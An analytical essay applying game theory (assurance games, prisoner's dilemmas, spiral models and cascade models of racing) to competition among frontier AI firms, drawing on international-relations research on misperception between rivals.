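# Do AI Firms Race Because They Misjudge Each Other? Assurance Games Mistaken for Prisoner's Dilemmas

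## The two games and the belief that separates them

Frontier AI firms, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the most capable AI models. They compete for customers, researchers and investment, and a firm that spends longer on safety work may lose ground to one that spends less. Researchers often analyse this competition with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two standard models, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, can both end with every firm developing at full speed, but they differ in why this happens and what could stop it.

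Suppose that two frontier AI firms would each slow down if it were sure the other would too, but neither is sure, so both race. Something like this may be happening now. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), who recount these events in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also name an obstacle: each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

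Restraint here means choosing to develop or release more capable models more slowly than the firm could. Racing means developing as fast as the firm can and accepting less time for safety work. Treating a firm as a single decision-maker is a simplification, since investors, executives and researchers in one company can want different things. Reducing its choice to two speeds is also a simplification. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use a similar two-option model of AI companies. They acknowledge that it leaves out degrees of cooperation, companies that neglect safety without deciding to, and rivals that cannot tell whether a company is keeping an agreement.

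### The payoffs

The tables below give firm A's payoff first and firm B's second. A payoff sums up everything the firm cares about, including profit, its position among rivals and the danger of a disaster. The numbers are illustrative. This is the assurance game:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both firms like mutual restraint best. A firm that races while its rival holds back gets ahead but runs a higher risk of disaster, so its payoff is 3 instead of 4. Holding back alone is the worst result. Another name for this game is the stag hunt, which the international relations website E-IR traces to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can bring down a stag only together, but any of them may settle for smaller prey if he doubts the others will stay at their posts.

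Now raise one number. Racing alone pays 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first firm to reach some capability captures most of the market, or because the added risk is small. The result is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back.

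A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both firms race, while the assurance game also has a second, in which both restrain themselves.

### The belief threshold

What A should do in the assurance game depends on how likely it thinks B is to restrain itself. Call that probability *p*. Restraint gives A a payoff of 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 4*p*. Racing gives 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, which comes to 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when

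4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* > 2/3.

Restraint is A's best choice only if A thinks the probability that its rival will also show restraint is at least two-thirds. This is A's belief threshold, at which it is indifferent between restraint and racing. A firm that puts the probability at 60 per cent will race, even though it would prefer that both firms slow down and thinks its rival probably will.

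In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, and the expected payoff from restraint is 4*p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is above 2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the game has no belief threshold, and a firm would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint.

For any such table, let *L* be what a firm loses by holding back when its rival races (here 2 − 0 = 2), and let *G* be what it gains by holding back when its rival does too (here 4 − 3 = 1). The threshold is *L*/(*L* + *G*), which here is two-thirds. Changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction that favours cooperation lowers the threshold to one-half. These four changes match four of the five factors that Askell and colleagues list as favourable to cooperation: more to gain from cooperating together, less to lose from cooperating alone, less to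 gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and more to lose if nobody cooperates. The remaining factor is trust, which is *p*.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude from the same arithmetic that states don't need a perfect way to check a rival's conduct, because the threshold is always below certainty. They are right, but the threshold can still be very high. If the payoff from racing alone were 3.9 instead of 3, a firm would need to be about 95 per cent sure that its rival would not race.

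### Why the two games look alike from outside

Suppose both firms have assurance-game payoffs, but A wrongly thinks B has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. A then expects B to race, because racing is the best choice for any firm with those payoffs. With *p* at zero, restraint would bring A nothing and racing would bring it 2, so A races. Its reasoning is valid, but it starts from a false premise about B. B then sees the same behavior it would see if A really did prefer to race alone.

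The psychologist Scott Plous called it a perceptual dilemma when both sides make this mistake. An unconditional racer races whatever it expects others to do, while a conditional restrainer holds back if it is sufficiently confident that others will. Below that confidence threshold both race, so a firm's record of racing is weak evidence of which kind it is.

Political scientists use the broader term "security dilemma" for situations in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other less secure. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, note that the problem is worst when offensive and defensive capabilities are hard to tell apart. AI development seems a fair example, since a larger training run works equally well for overtaking a rival and for keeping up with one. Slantchev (2005), in *The Security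 Dilemma*, a lecture on international relations, concludes that reassuring a potential opponent can matter as much as deterring it. But reassurance only works on an opponent that would hold back if reassured, and whether rival AI firms would do so is in dispute.

### Four causes of racing

A firm may race because it is mistaken about its rival's preferences, as in the example above. It then needs credible evidence of what the rival wants. Askell and colleagues observe that some collective action problems come from mistaken beliefs about the value of cooperating and defecting, and that correcting those beliefs is then enough to solve them. The evidence has to be credible because an unconditional racer does best when its rival slows down, so it has a strong reason to claim that it prefers restraint.

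A mistake about the rival's beliefs is easier to overlook. Suppose A knows that B would like mutual restraint, but thinks that B sees A as an unconditional racer. A then expects B to race in self-defence, so A races too. A is wrong about a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what someone else believes. More evidence of B's good intentions will not help, because A never doubted them. A has to learn that B does not see it as an unconditional racer. Common knowledge is better still, meaning something that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. An open exchange in front of both firms comes closer to producing it than separate private conversations do. Askell and colleagues think common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation.

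A firm can also race out of justified uncertainty, without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose the evidence leaves even odds that B will race. With *p* at one-half, restraint is worth 2 to A and racing is worth 2.5, so A is right to race. B may turn out to have been willing to hold back, but A had no way of knowing this, and urging A to be more trusting means asking it to believe more than it knows. Verified information about B's conduct would help, and so would a lower threshold. If a firm that held back alone could keep more of its position, so that this outcome was worth 1.5 instead of 0, the threshold would drop to one-third and restraint would be the right choice at the same even odds.

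Finally, the firms may be in a real prisoner's dilemma. In that case, correcting their beliefs will not lead to restraint, and the payoffs have to change. A penalty of 2 on a firm that races alone turns the second table back into the first, the assurance game. This does not guarantee restraint, because mutual racing is still an equilibrium of that game. A penalty of more than 2 on every firm that races, alone or not, makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does.

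Repeated play can also change the payoffs, without any outside authority. Suppose the firms play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with an even chance of another round after each one. Each firm chooses either to race always or to follow a conditional policy of restraint until its rival races, after which it races for good. If both follow the conditional policy, each expects a total of 8. If both always race, each expects 4. If one always races and the other follows the conditional policy, the constant racer expects 7 and the other expects 2. Those totals form an assurance game, and its threshold is again two-thirds. Askell and colleagues note more generally that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may resemble a stag hunt, and they think one-shot tables tend to be too pessimistic.

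How far this applies to AI depends on whether the race ends. Abraham and colleagues assume it ends when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning a system that can substitute for people in most or all economically and militarily relevant mental work. In their model, AGI's arrival also ends the threat of later punishment, so restraint is easier to sustain when the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is small. Askell and colleagues think AI development could instead be a perpetual contest to stay ahead.

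Askell and colleagues point out that whatever would solve the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but only some of the changes that solve the stag hunt would solve the prisoner's dilemma. This is an argument for enforcement when nobody can tell which game the firms are in, though not a conclusive one, because they also warn that poorly designed regulation can discourage innovation and even increase the risks to the public.

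### How researchers classify the AI race

Few of the published models are about firms. Askell and colleagues write about companies but do not commit to either game, and they leave open whether an AI race will produce a collective action problem at all. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximising firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing (developing more slowly) are both equilibria, as in the assurance game. At high risk, only pacing is an equilibrium. Fear for their own profits is enough to slow these firms down, even without concern for the public. Under pacing, a firm that has fallen behind still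 races until it catches up.

When the risk is low, the firms may not even regret the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who both skimp on safety do better in each round than two who are both careful, which game theorists call Deadlock. The game becomes a dilemma only because risk builds up over the whole race, so two careful players do better overall once the maximum risk passes about 13 per cent.

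The other classifications mostly concern states, usually the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman use "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game, to describe a race to artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks). They argue that such a race would risk war, loss of control over the technology and an extreme concentration of power at home, so a state would not want to race if it believed its rival would abstain.

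Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same game in stages. They start from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. They cut mutual racing to 1, because a race is more dangerous than its advocates allow, and racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain domination. Even then, a state does at least as well by racing, whatever its rival does. The game becomes a stag hunt only when they raise mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one-third, though they caution against putting much weight on the exact numbers. A defender of racing could accept the first two changes and reject the third, by denying that rival states can cooperate well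 enough to get the extra payoff.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, the type of game depends on whether a country's expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger, and in a coordination game with two equilibria if the cost is larger. The belief threshold implied by these payoffs is the gain divided by the cost. A gain of 2 and a cost of 3 give two-thirds again. If the gain stays at 2 and the cost rises to 10, a one-in-five chance of the rival's restraint is enough. If the cost is 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and there is no threshold.

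*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a second RAND paper, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China whose dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. In this analysis, repeated play, destabilising new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive attack all make matters worse. Conditions for cooperation could emerge only once the analysis includes cumulative risks, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals.

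These results apply only partly to firms. Much of the case for a trust dilemma between states depends on the danger of war, and firms do not fight wars with each other. Unlike states, firms also have governments above them that can impose penalties. But losing control of a powerful system would threaten rival firms as much as rival states.

The two players can also have different preferences. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which is also about states, finds conditions under which each side would pause if assured that the other would too, and others under which racing is the only stable outcome. Under a third set of conditions, the leader prefers to pause but the laggard prefers to race because it sees a chance to overtake. A leading firm in that position would be right to distrust its rival, even though the firm itself wanted to pause.

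## How rivals come to misread each other

The fullest account of how one side comes to misjudge another is the spiral model, which is about states. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, described it in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* and returned to it in a 1978 article.

### The spiral model

A spiral can start with a state that wants only to keep what it has. It fears an attack, so it builds up its arms. It knows that it means no harm and assumes that its rival knows this too. But the rival doesn't know this, so it becomes afraid and builds up its own arms. The first state believes it has given the rival nothing to fear, so it concludes that the rival is planning aggression and arms further. The rival reasons in the same way. Two states that would both have settled for the status quo end up in an arms race, and each has what looks like good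 evidence that the other is hostile.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traces such misreadings to two failures of empathy. Leaders don't see that their own arms may alarm others, and so they don't see that others may be arming out of fear. His example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Tom Connally agreed, and compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By this reasoning, a Soviet objection to NATO was evidence that the Soviets planned aggression.

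In a spiral, a state underestimates how much its rival fears it, which is an error in a second-order belief. Because the state does not expect the rival to act in self-defence, it mistakes defensive moves for aggression. A state that overestimates its rival's fear at least expects the rival to defend itself.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a state can misjudge its rival by overlooking the rival's fear. Suppose the state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its rival is aggressive, and then sees the rival arm. An aggressive rival would certainly have armed. If the state believes that a peaceful rival had nothing to fear and would have armed only one time in ten, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) raises the chance of aggression to about 83 per cent. If the state understands that a peaceful but frightened rival would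 have armed four times in five, the same evidence raises the chance to only about 38 per cent.

Some spirals don't depend on this mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals*, the political scientist Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral, and distinguishes types with different causes and solutions. In one type, a state takes steps to protect itself, knowing they will threaten others. In another, a state provokes its rival without meaning to, then sees the rival's hostility as unprovoked. Telling a state how it looks to its rival might help in the second case, but would probably do little in the first, because the state already knows its actions are threatening.

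### The deterrence model

Jervis contrasted the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which the rival really is aggressive. Domsalla writes in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, a summary of Jervis's 1976 book, that deterrence theorists mainly fear an aggressor will think its opponents too weak or irresolute to stop it. A concession meant to calm such a rival looks like weakness and encourages it to demand more.

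In a course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, Van Evera describes the spiral and deterrence models as mirror images. Both explain war by misperception, with a state adopting a policy in the false hope that its opponent will comply. In the spiral model the state threatens when it should have reassured, and in the deterrence model it makes concessions when it should have stood firm. Van Evera adds that sometimes either approach would work and sometimes neither would, but often one works while the other makes things worse.

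Knowing about spirals does not prevent the opposite error of mistaking an aggressor for a rival with limited aims, and may even encourage it. Jervis recounts that British leaders in the 1930s were predisposed, partly by their views on the causes of the First World War, to believe that Hitler wanted only to settle limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany satisfied with the status quo, but against Hitler it helped to destroy Europe.

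Most people's instincts seem to favour retaliation and standing firm. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer report four studies, including an experiment that put people under time pressure and an analysis of texts by American foreign policy officials during the Cold War. Quick judgment favoured these hardline responses, while careful thought tended towards diplomacy. They argue that the instinct evolved because it solved real problems of deterrence in the human past. So a leader who instinctively distrusts a rival may be right, but the instinct itself is weak evidence either way.

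A state cannot always tell from a rival's behavior whether the rival is driven by hope of gain or fear of loss. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, notes that either motive can produce the same hostile acts. He reasons that if behavior alone revealed the motive, states would presumably recognise a security dilemma when they were in one and try to cope with it.

### The psychology of misreading

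People tend to attribute a rival's acts to its character and their own to circumstances. A state that feels it has no choice but to arm may therefore think its rival is arming because of what it is like. People also tend to assume that whatever others do is deliberate, which is called intentionality bias. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and colleagues, 2022) tested this bias in three large group experiments, along with reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it. Groups were just as susceptible as individuals, whether they had a hierarchy or decided as equals, with no significant improvement from either structure. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones.

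People also fit new evidence to what they already believe. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how the United States judged Soviet intentions under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term, and how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions before the Second World War. She argues that leaders with hawkish views of an adversary tend to discount even acts of reassurance that require a real sacrifice. They may decide that the act is a trick, or that the adversary did it for economic or domestic reasons unrelated to its foreign policy. Leaders also give a lot of weight to vivid impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies concentrate on counting weapons, so leaders and agencies in the same government can judge a rival differently.

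Two people who apply Bayes' rule correctly will still disagree after seeing the same evidence if they started far apart, so giving weight to prior beliefs is not in itself a mistake. Yarhi-Milo argues that the mistake is leaving a belief unchanged when the evidence ought to have moved it at least a little. An experiment suggests that groups are especially prone to revising their beliefs too little. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) asked individuals and groups to judge an adversary's resolve. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals and revised them less after receiving new information. Because resolve differs from hostility, the experiment bears only indirectly on whether a group would overlook a rival's willingness to cooperate.

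The third habit is failing to see how one looks to others. Jervis's 1978 article gives an example from before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He was right about Berlin, but the British often overlooked that their navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade in any quarrel, which the Germans knew very well.

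A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes in the same article, contains a cruder oversight. Its author compared the results if Britain alone built a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, if Russia alone built one, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the possibility that neither country would build one.

Experiments suggest that imagining a rival's point of view is an unreliable way to correct misreadings. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran a survey experiment in China and the United States. They found the kind of thinking that produces security dilemmas in both publics, and more of it among the Chinese respondents. Asking people to take the other side's perspective changed the policies they preferred, often towards escalation. The effect seems to depend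 on what people believed beforehand. Somebody who already thinks the rival is hostile may just imagine a hostile plan in more detail. Abbe (2026) is similarly cautious in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph on American competition with China. She considers perspective-taking necessary, but warns that American observers tend to project their own way of thinking onto the other side, while Chinese observers tend to see an adversary.

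Being ahead may not make a side feel safer. *The Damocles Delusion* combines data on Russian elites, a US experiment and a text analysis of American Cold War documents. In all three, a greater sense of one's country's power went with a greater sense of threat.

Many of these experiments tested members of the public rather than political or business leaders, though this may matter less than it seems. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) combined 162 comparisons from experiments that tested both political elites and ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Experiments on how people judge foreign states may still be a poor guide to how executives judge competitors, many of whom they know personally.

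### Plous's surveys of the superpowers

Scott Plous tried to find out whether the United States and the Soviet Union were making the mistake Jervis had described. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed US senators and a group of surrogates for the Soviet leadership, and supplemented the surveys with a review of American and Soviet political declarations. He analysed how each side valued the four possible outcomes of an arms race: both arm, both disarm, or either side arms while the other disarms. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players see the same table of payoffs. Plous concluded that the superpowers each saw a different table, and that neither table showed the real payoffs.

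*The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) defines the perceptual dilemma by three conditions. Both sides prefer mutual arms reductions to every other outcome, both want above all to avoid disarming while the other side arms, and both believe that the other side would most like to be the only one armed. The assurance game shares the first two conditions, so the harm comes from the third, the false belief about the other side. In a laboratory experiment (Plous, 1987), disarmament initiatives led to more cooperation in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that the difference between the two matters in practice.

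For the 1993 article, Plous asked outsiders, members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset, to estimate the preferences of Soviet and American leaders. He counts their answers as further evidence of a perceptual dilemma. But he accepts that the superpowers' preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, and argues only that a perceptual dilemma had become the better description by the time he wrote.

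The surveys have several weaknesses. The Soviet half of the 1985 evidence comes from stand-ins for Soviet leaders. These stand-ins may know official policy well and still be wrong about what the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, would have accepted. Senators vote on treaties and budgets but do not decide alone what the United States builds.

A more serious problem is that respondents may give socially desirable answers. Politicians have good reason to say they want both sides to disarm, whether or not they do, and there is little to stop them from attributing the worst motives to the enemy. If both sides answer this way, each will claim to want mutual disarmament and accuse the other of wanting to arm alone, which is exactly the pattern Plous's theory predicts. It is therefore hard to tell from survey answers whether the two sides misread each other or are just trying to look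 good, and public declarations are even less reliable.

The Australian and Israeli legislators had less reason to flatter either superpower, but they had no special knowledge of what the superpowers' leaders wanted. Their answers are evidence of how the superpowers looked to them.

A simple choice between arming and disarming also leaves out the terms of a deal. A senator could sincerely prefer mutual disarmament but reject every treaty the Soviet Union would sign, because they disagreed over inspections or which weapons to eliminate first.

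### Evidence that the distrust was justified

After Plous's first article, researchers put the question to other Australians and got different answers. The federal parliamentarians and members of the Chamber of Commerce, the army and peace groups they surveyed more often saw a prisoner's dilemma between the superpowers than a perceptual dilemma. The groups differed somewhat, but respondents often thought both countries were aggressive, and they did not think nuclear war was unlikely. This counts against the idea that informed outsiders could see a misunderstanding that the superpowers had missed. It is weak evidence about the superpowers' real preferences, since outsiders can make the same mistake as the rivals.

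Government records are better evidence. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 1990) uses declassified American documents to study the disarmament talks of the mid-1950s. By May 1955 the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, yet the talks failed. Evangelista concludes that the United States did not want an agreement at the time. He classifies the game as Deadlock because the United States preferred mutual arming to mutual disarmament, so a more accurate view of the Soviet Union would not have changed its choice.

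Evangelista's sources include National Security Council minutes and June 1955 memoranda by the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson. The Reagan administration refused in 1982 to release much of Wilson's memorandum, and he obtained the full text only in July 1989. A Soviet leader who suspected in 1955 that the Americans were not negotiating in earnest would have been right, but could not have checked this against the full memorandum for another 34 years.

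Evangelista also criticises theories that treat a state as a single actor, because they leave out domestic pressures to build weapons, and he doubts explanations based on the mental habits of individual leaders. A president may understand his rival well and still be unable or unwilling to overrule his own military.

This case weakens the kind of evidence Plous used, because anyone who judged American preferences in 1955 by whether American diplomats took part in the talks would have got them wrong. It does not refute Plous, who was writing about a later period and allowed that things had once been different.

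Jervis came to doubt that the Cold War as a whole was a misunderstanding. In a 2001 article, he reviewed what historians had learned from newly opened archives. He argued that if the conflict had been a security dilemma, the records should show that both sides feared each other, regretted the hostility and would have welcomed ways to reduce it. Mostly, he did not find this. Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home, and it is hard to see what could have made him feel secure short of American withdrawal from Western Europe. His successors did not want to freeze the status quo, because they expected communism to spread and thought it their duty to help. The United States would have been glad to freeze it but thought this impossible, so it often pursued offensive tactics. At best, Jervis concluded, the root of the conflict was a clash of social systems. In *Psychology and Security*,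 an essay looking back on his career, he also doubts that either more hostility or more conciliation would have ended the Cold War sooner.

Jervis made a partial exception for the arms race, which was Plous's subject. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union could retaliate even after an American first strike. From then on, he argued, leaders on both sides were driven by fear of inferiority rather than hope of gain, and more empathy and political ingenuity could have moved them towards a common interest. His clearest example is the Soviet army in Europe, which was arranged for an offensive. He saw no reason to believe that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked all-out attack after 1950, but Western leaders had to assume the worst. The United States responded with larger strategic forces and more options for using them, which in turn threatened the Soviet Union.

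Rivals can have a real conflict of interest and still race harder than it requires. Two AI firms might correctly believe that each wants to beat the other in the market, but misjudge how much danger the other would accept to do it.

### What would show the same error among AI firms

The four payoffs in Plous's surveys apply easily to firms, but asking only one firm about them would not be enough. The table shows, from firm A's perspective, three situations that are easy to confuse.

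| | What A likes best | What A thinks B likes best | What B really likes best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual dilemma | Mutual restraint | B racing alone | Mutual restraint |
| Accurate distrust | Mutual restraint | B racing alone | B racing alone |
| Prisoner's dilemma | A racing alone | B racing alone | B racing alone |

A would give the same honest answers about itself and its rival in the first two rows, which differ only in B's real preference. A researcher would therefore have to ask both firms the same questions and compare each firm's estimate of its rival with the rival's own answer.

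Political scientists have measured how one group misreads another. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby, Monten and colleagues (2026) compared what foreign policy elites thought the American public believed with what the public said it believed. They used seven paired surveys, conducted between 2004 and 2024, of 4,852 elites and 13,687 members of the public. Elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was, mostly because they relied on stereotypes of the public, not because they projected their own opinions onto it. The same design could be used to study AI firms, but it would be harder because there are only a handful of firms, the people whose answers matter are few and easily identified, and each firm has a commercial reason to mislead the others.

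Knowing how a firm ranks the outcomes would not be enough either. A researcher would need to know how much better or worse each outcome is for the firm to work out its belief threshold, and would then have to ask how likely the firm thinks its rival is to show restraint. To apply the spiral model, the researcher would also need to ask about second-order beliefs, specifically how threatening firm A thinks it looks to firm B. If A thinks B sees it as harmless when B actually sees it as reckless, A could misread whatever B does next.

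Answers to such questions would face the same doubts as the senators' answers, and so would AI firms' public statements. *Perceived Images* (Frei, 1986), a United Nations study of how the American and Soviet governments saw each other, drew on documents that reflected the top leadership's views and on interviews with officials in Washington and Moscow. Frei cautioned that the findings described declared policy, not actual behavior, and that practical politics left more room for cooperation than the statements suggested. In the 1955 talks, by contrast, the diplomacy looked more cooperative than the policy behind it. Internal documents, such as board papers and plans for what to do if a rival slows down, would be more convincing than interviews or public statements, especially if the people who wrote them never expected outsiders to read them.

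Preferences can also change. Jervis pointed out in 1978 that leaders who support the status quo cannot bind their successors. A firm might judge its rival's current chief executive correctly and still have good reason to worry about the next one, or about what investors will demand in a year. That worry would not be a misperception even if a survey found goodwill on both sides.

Finally, a firm that misjudges its rival might have raced anyway. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, distinguishes misperceptions of an adversary's capabilities, of its intentions, and of third parties. He treats identifying a misperception and assessing its effect as separate problems. Suppose a firm needs to be two-thirds sure of its rival's restraint before it will hold back. It puts the probability at 30 per cent, when the full evidence supports 60. The firm has badly misjudged its rival, but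 correcting the mistake would not stop it from racing. To blame the race on the misreading, a researcher would have to show that the correct figure is above the firm's threshold. Two firms that learned to trust each other might also keep racing because a third would race regardless.

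## How a small doubt can make every firm race

Even a small, well-founded doubt about each other can make two firms race when both would prefer that neither did. Baliga and Sjöström proved this in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) for two states deciding whether to build a new weapon. *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), by the same two economists, gives a simpler version and also covers messages, provocateurs and arms inspections. The trap is named after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought most people would keep the peace if they could count on others to do so. Wicked people may be few, Hobbes wrote, but "because we cannot distinguish them, there is a necessity of suspecting".

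### Three kinds of firm

In the model applied to AI, two firms each decide whether to race without seeing the other's choice. Racing lowers a firm's payoff by *c*, which can reflect money spent, the danger of a disaster and its leaders' own reluctance. A firm that races alone gains *m*, and a firm that holds back alone loses *d*, which is larger than *m*. Each firm knows *m*, *d* and its own *c*, but knows only how likely each possible value of its rival's *c* is. The table gives one firm's payoffs.

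| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm restrains itself | 0 | −*d* |
| Firm races | *m* − *c* | −*c* |

If the rival holds back, racing is better when *c* is below *m*. If the rival races, the threshold is *d* instead. A firm with *c* below *m* is therefore an unconditional racer, and a firm with *c* between *m* and *d* is a conditional restrainer. A firm with *c* above *d* never races, because it would rather fall behind than race to keep up.

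Conditional restrainers all have assurance-game payoffs, but some need much more reassurance than others. The belief threshold in this model is (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *m*). If *m* is 0.2 and *d* is 5, a firm with a cost of 1.8 has the familiar threshold of two-thirds. A firm with a cost of 0.3 must be 98 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint, while a firm with a cost of 4 need only be 21 per cent sure.

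The lower a firm's cost, the more willing it is to race, so its rival's behavior comes down to a cutoff, *x*. The rival races if its cost is below *x* and holds back otherwise. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of types, meaning possible values of *c*, that lie below *x*. This is also the probability that the rival races. Restraint then has an expected payoff of −*dF*(*x*), and racing has one of *m*(1 − *F*(*x*)) − *c*. Racing is better when

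*c* < *m* + *F*(*x*)(*d* − *m*).

The right-hand side is the firm's own best cutoff. It equals *m* if the rival is certain to hold back, and it rises to *d* if the rival is certain to race.

### How racing spreads

If *m* stays at 0.2, *d* stays at 5, and *c* is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 4, unconditional racers make up 5 per cent of types. The other 95 per cent are conditional restrainers, because no cost in this range is high enough to make a firm hold back whatever its rival does.

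Each firm can work out that its rival has at least a 5 per cent chance of racing. Given that risk, a firm does best to race if its cost is below a cutoff of 0.2 + 0.05 × 4.8, or 0.44. Firms with costs between 0.2 and 0.44 therefore race too, although they would hold back if they were sure their rival would. Now 11 per cent of types race, which raises the cutoff to 0.73 and the share to 18 per cent. As the firms continue this reasoning, before either of them acts, the share rises to about 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 per cent, and finally to 100. It then includes even the firm that needed only 21 per cent confidence that its rival would hold back.

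The steps get longer because raising the cutoff by 1 makes another quarter of all types race, which raises the next cutoff by 1.2. Starting with fewer unconditional racers only delays the result. If *m* were 0.02, unconditional racers would be one type in 200, and racing would still spread to every firm, but in eighteen rounds of reasoning instead of nine. Every firm could hold back only if *m* were exactly zero.

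Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 paper gives a general condition for this. If every type with a cost below *c* races, a firm with cost *c* has an expected loss of *F*(*c*)*d* from holding back. If this loss is at least *c* for every *c*, then every firm races, however small *m* is.

### Where the spread stops

If costs instead run from 0 to 8 and everything else stays the same, 2.5 per cent of types race unconditionally and 37.5 per cent never race because their costs are above 5. The share that races rises in ever smaller steps, from 2.5 per cent to 4, then 4.9, then 5.4, and never exceeds 6.25 per cent, where the cutoff is 0.5. At that point fear leads no more types to race, because 0.2 + 0.0625 × 4.8 is again 0.5.

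Firms that never race make this difference by limiting the chance that a rival races to at most 62.5 per cent, so no firm with a cost above 3.2 has a reason to race. That lowers the highest possible share of racers to 40 per cent, which reassures more firms and lowers it to 26.5 per cent, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, describe this as a benign spiral that counteracts the vicious one. Here the two spirals meet where 6.25 per cent of firms race. When costs went no higher than 4, the benign spiral could not start, because even the most reluctant firm would race against a rival that was certain to race.

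If costs are evenly spread and some firms never race, the final share of racers is the share of unconditional racers divided by the combined share of unconditional racers and firms that never race. In this example, that is 2.5 per cent divided by 40 per cent, or about 6 per cent. If costs ran from 0 to 5.2, unconditional racers and firms that never race would each make up only about 4 per cent of types, and half of all types would race.

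So a few firms that would never race could do a lot to keep others from racing, provided their rivals knew that such firms might exist. These firms may be scarce in frontier AI, though, because a firm willing to fall behind is unlikely to stay at the frontier.

### Racing without a false belief

In the earlier example, with costs between 0 and 4, two firms drawn at random have about a 90 per cent chance of both being conditional restrainers, yet they race every time. Each firm correctly believes that its rival probably prefers mutual restraint, and correctly expects it to race anyway. Universal racing therefore does not prove that firms misperceive each other.

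Jervis thought that spirals happen partly because the people caught in them do not understand them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, spirals happen even when the players understand them perfectly. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) had already shown that a military build-up can make even a rational, unbiased rival more afraid.

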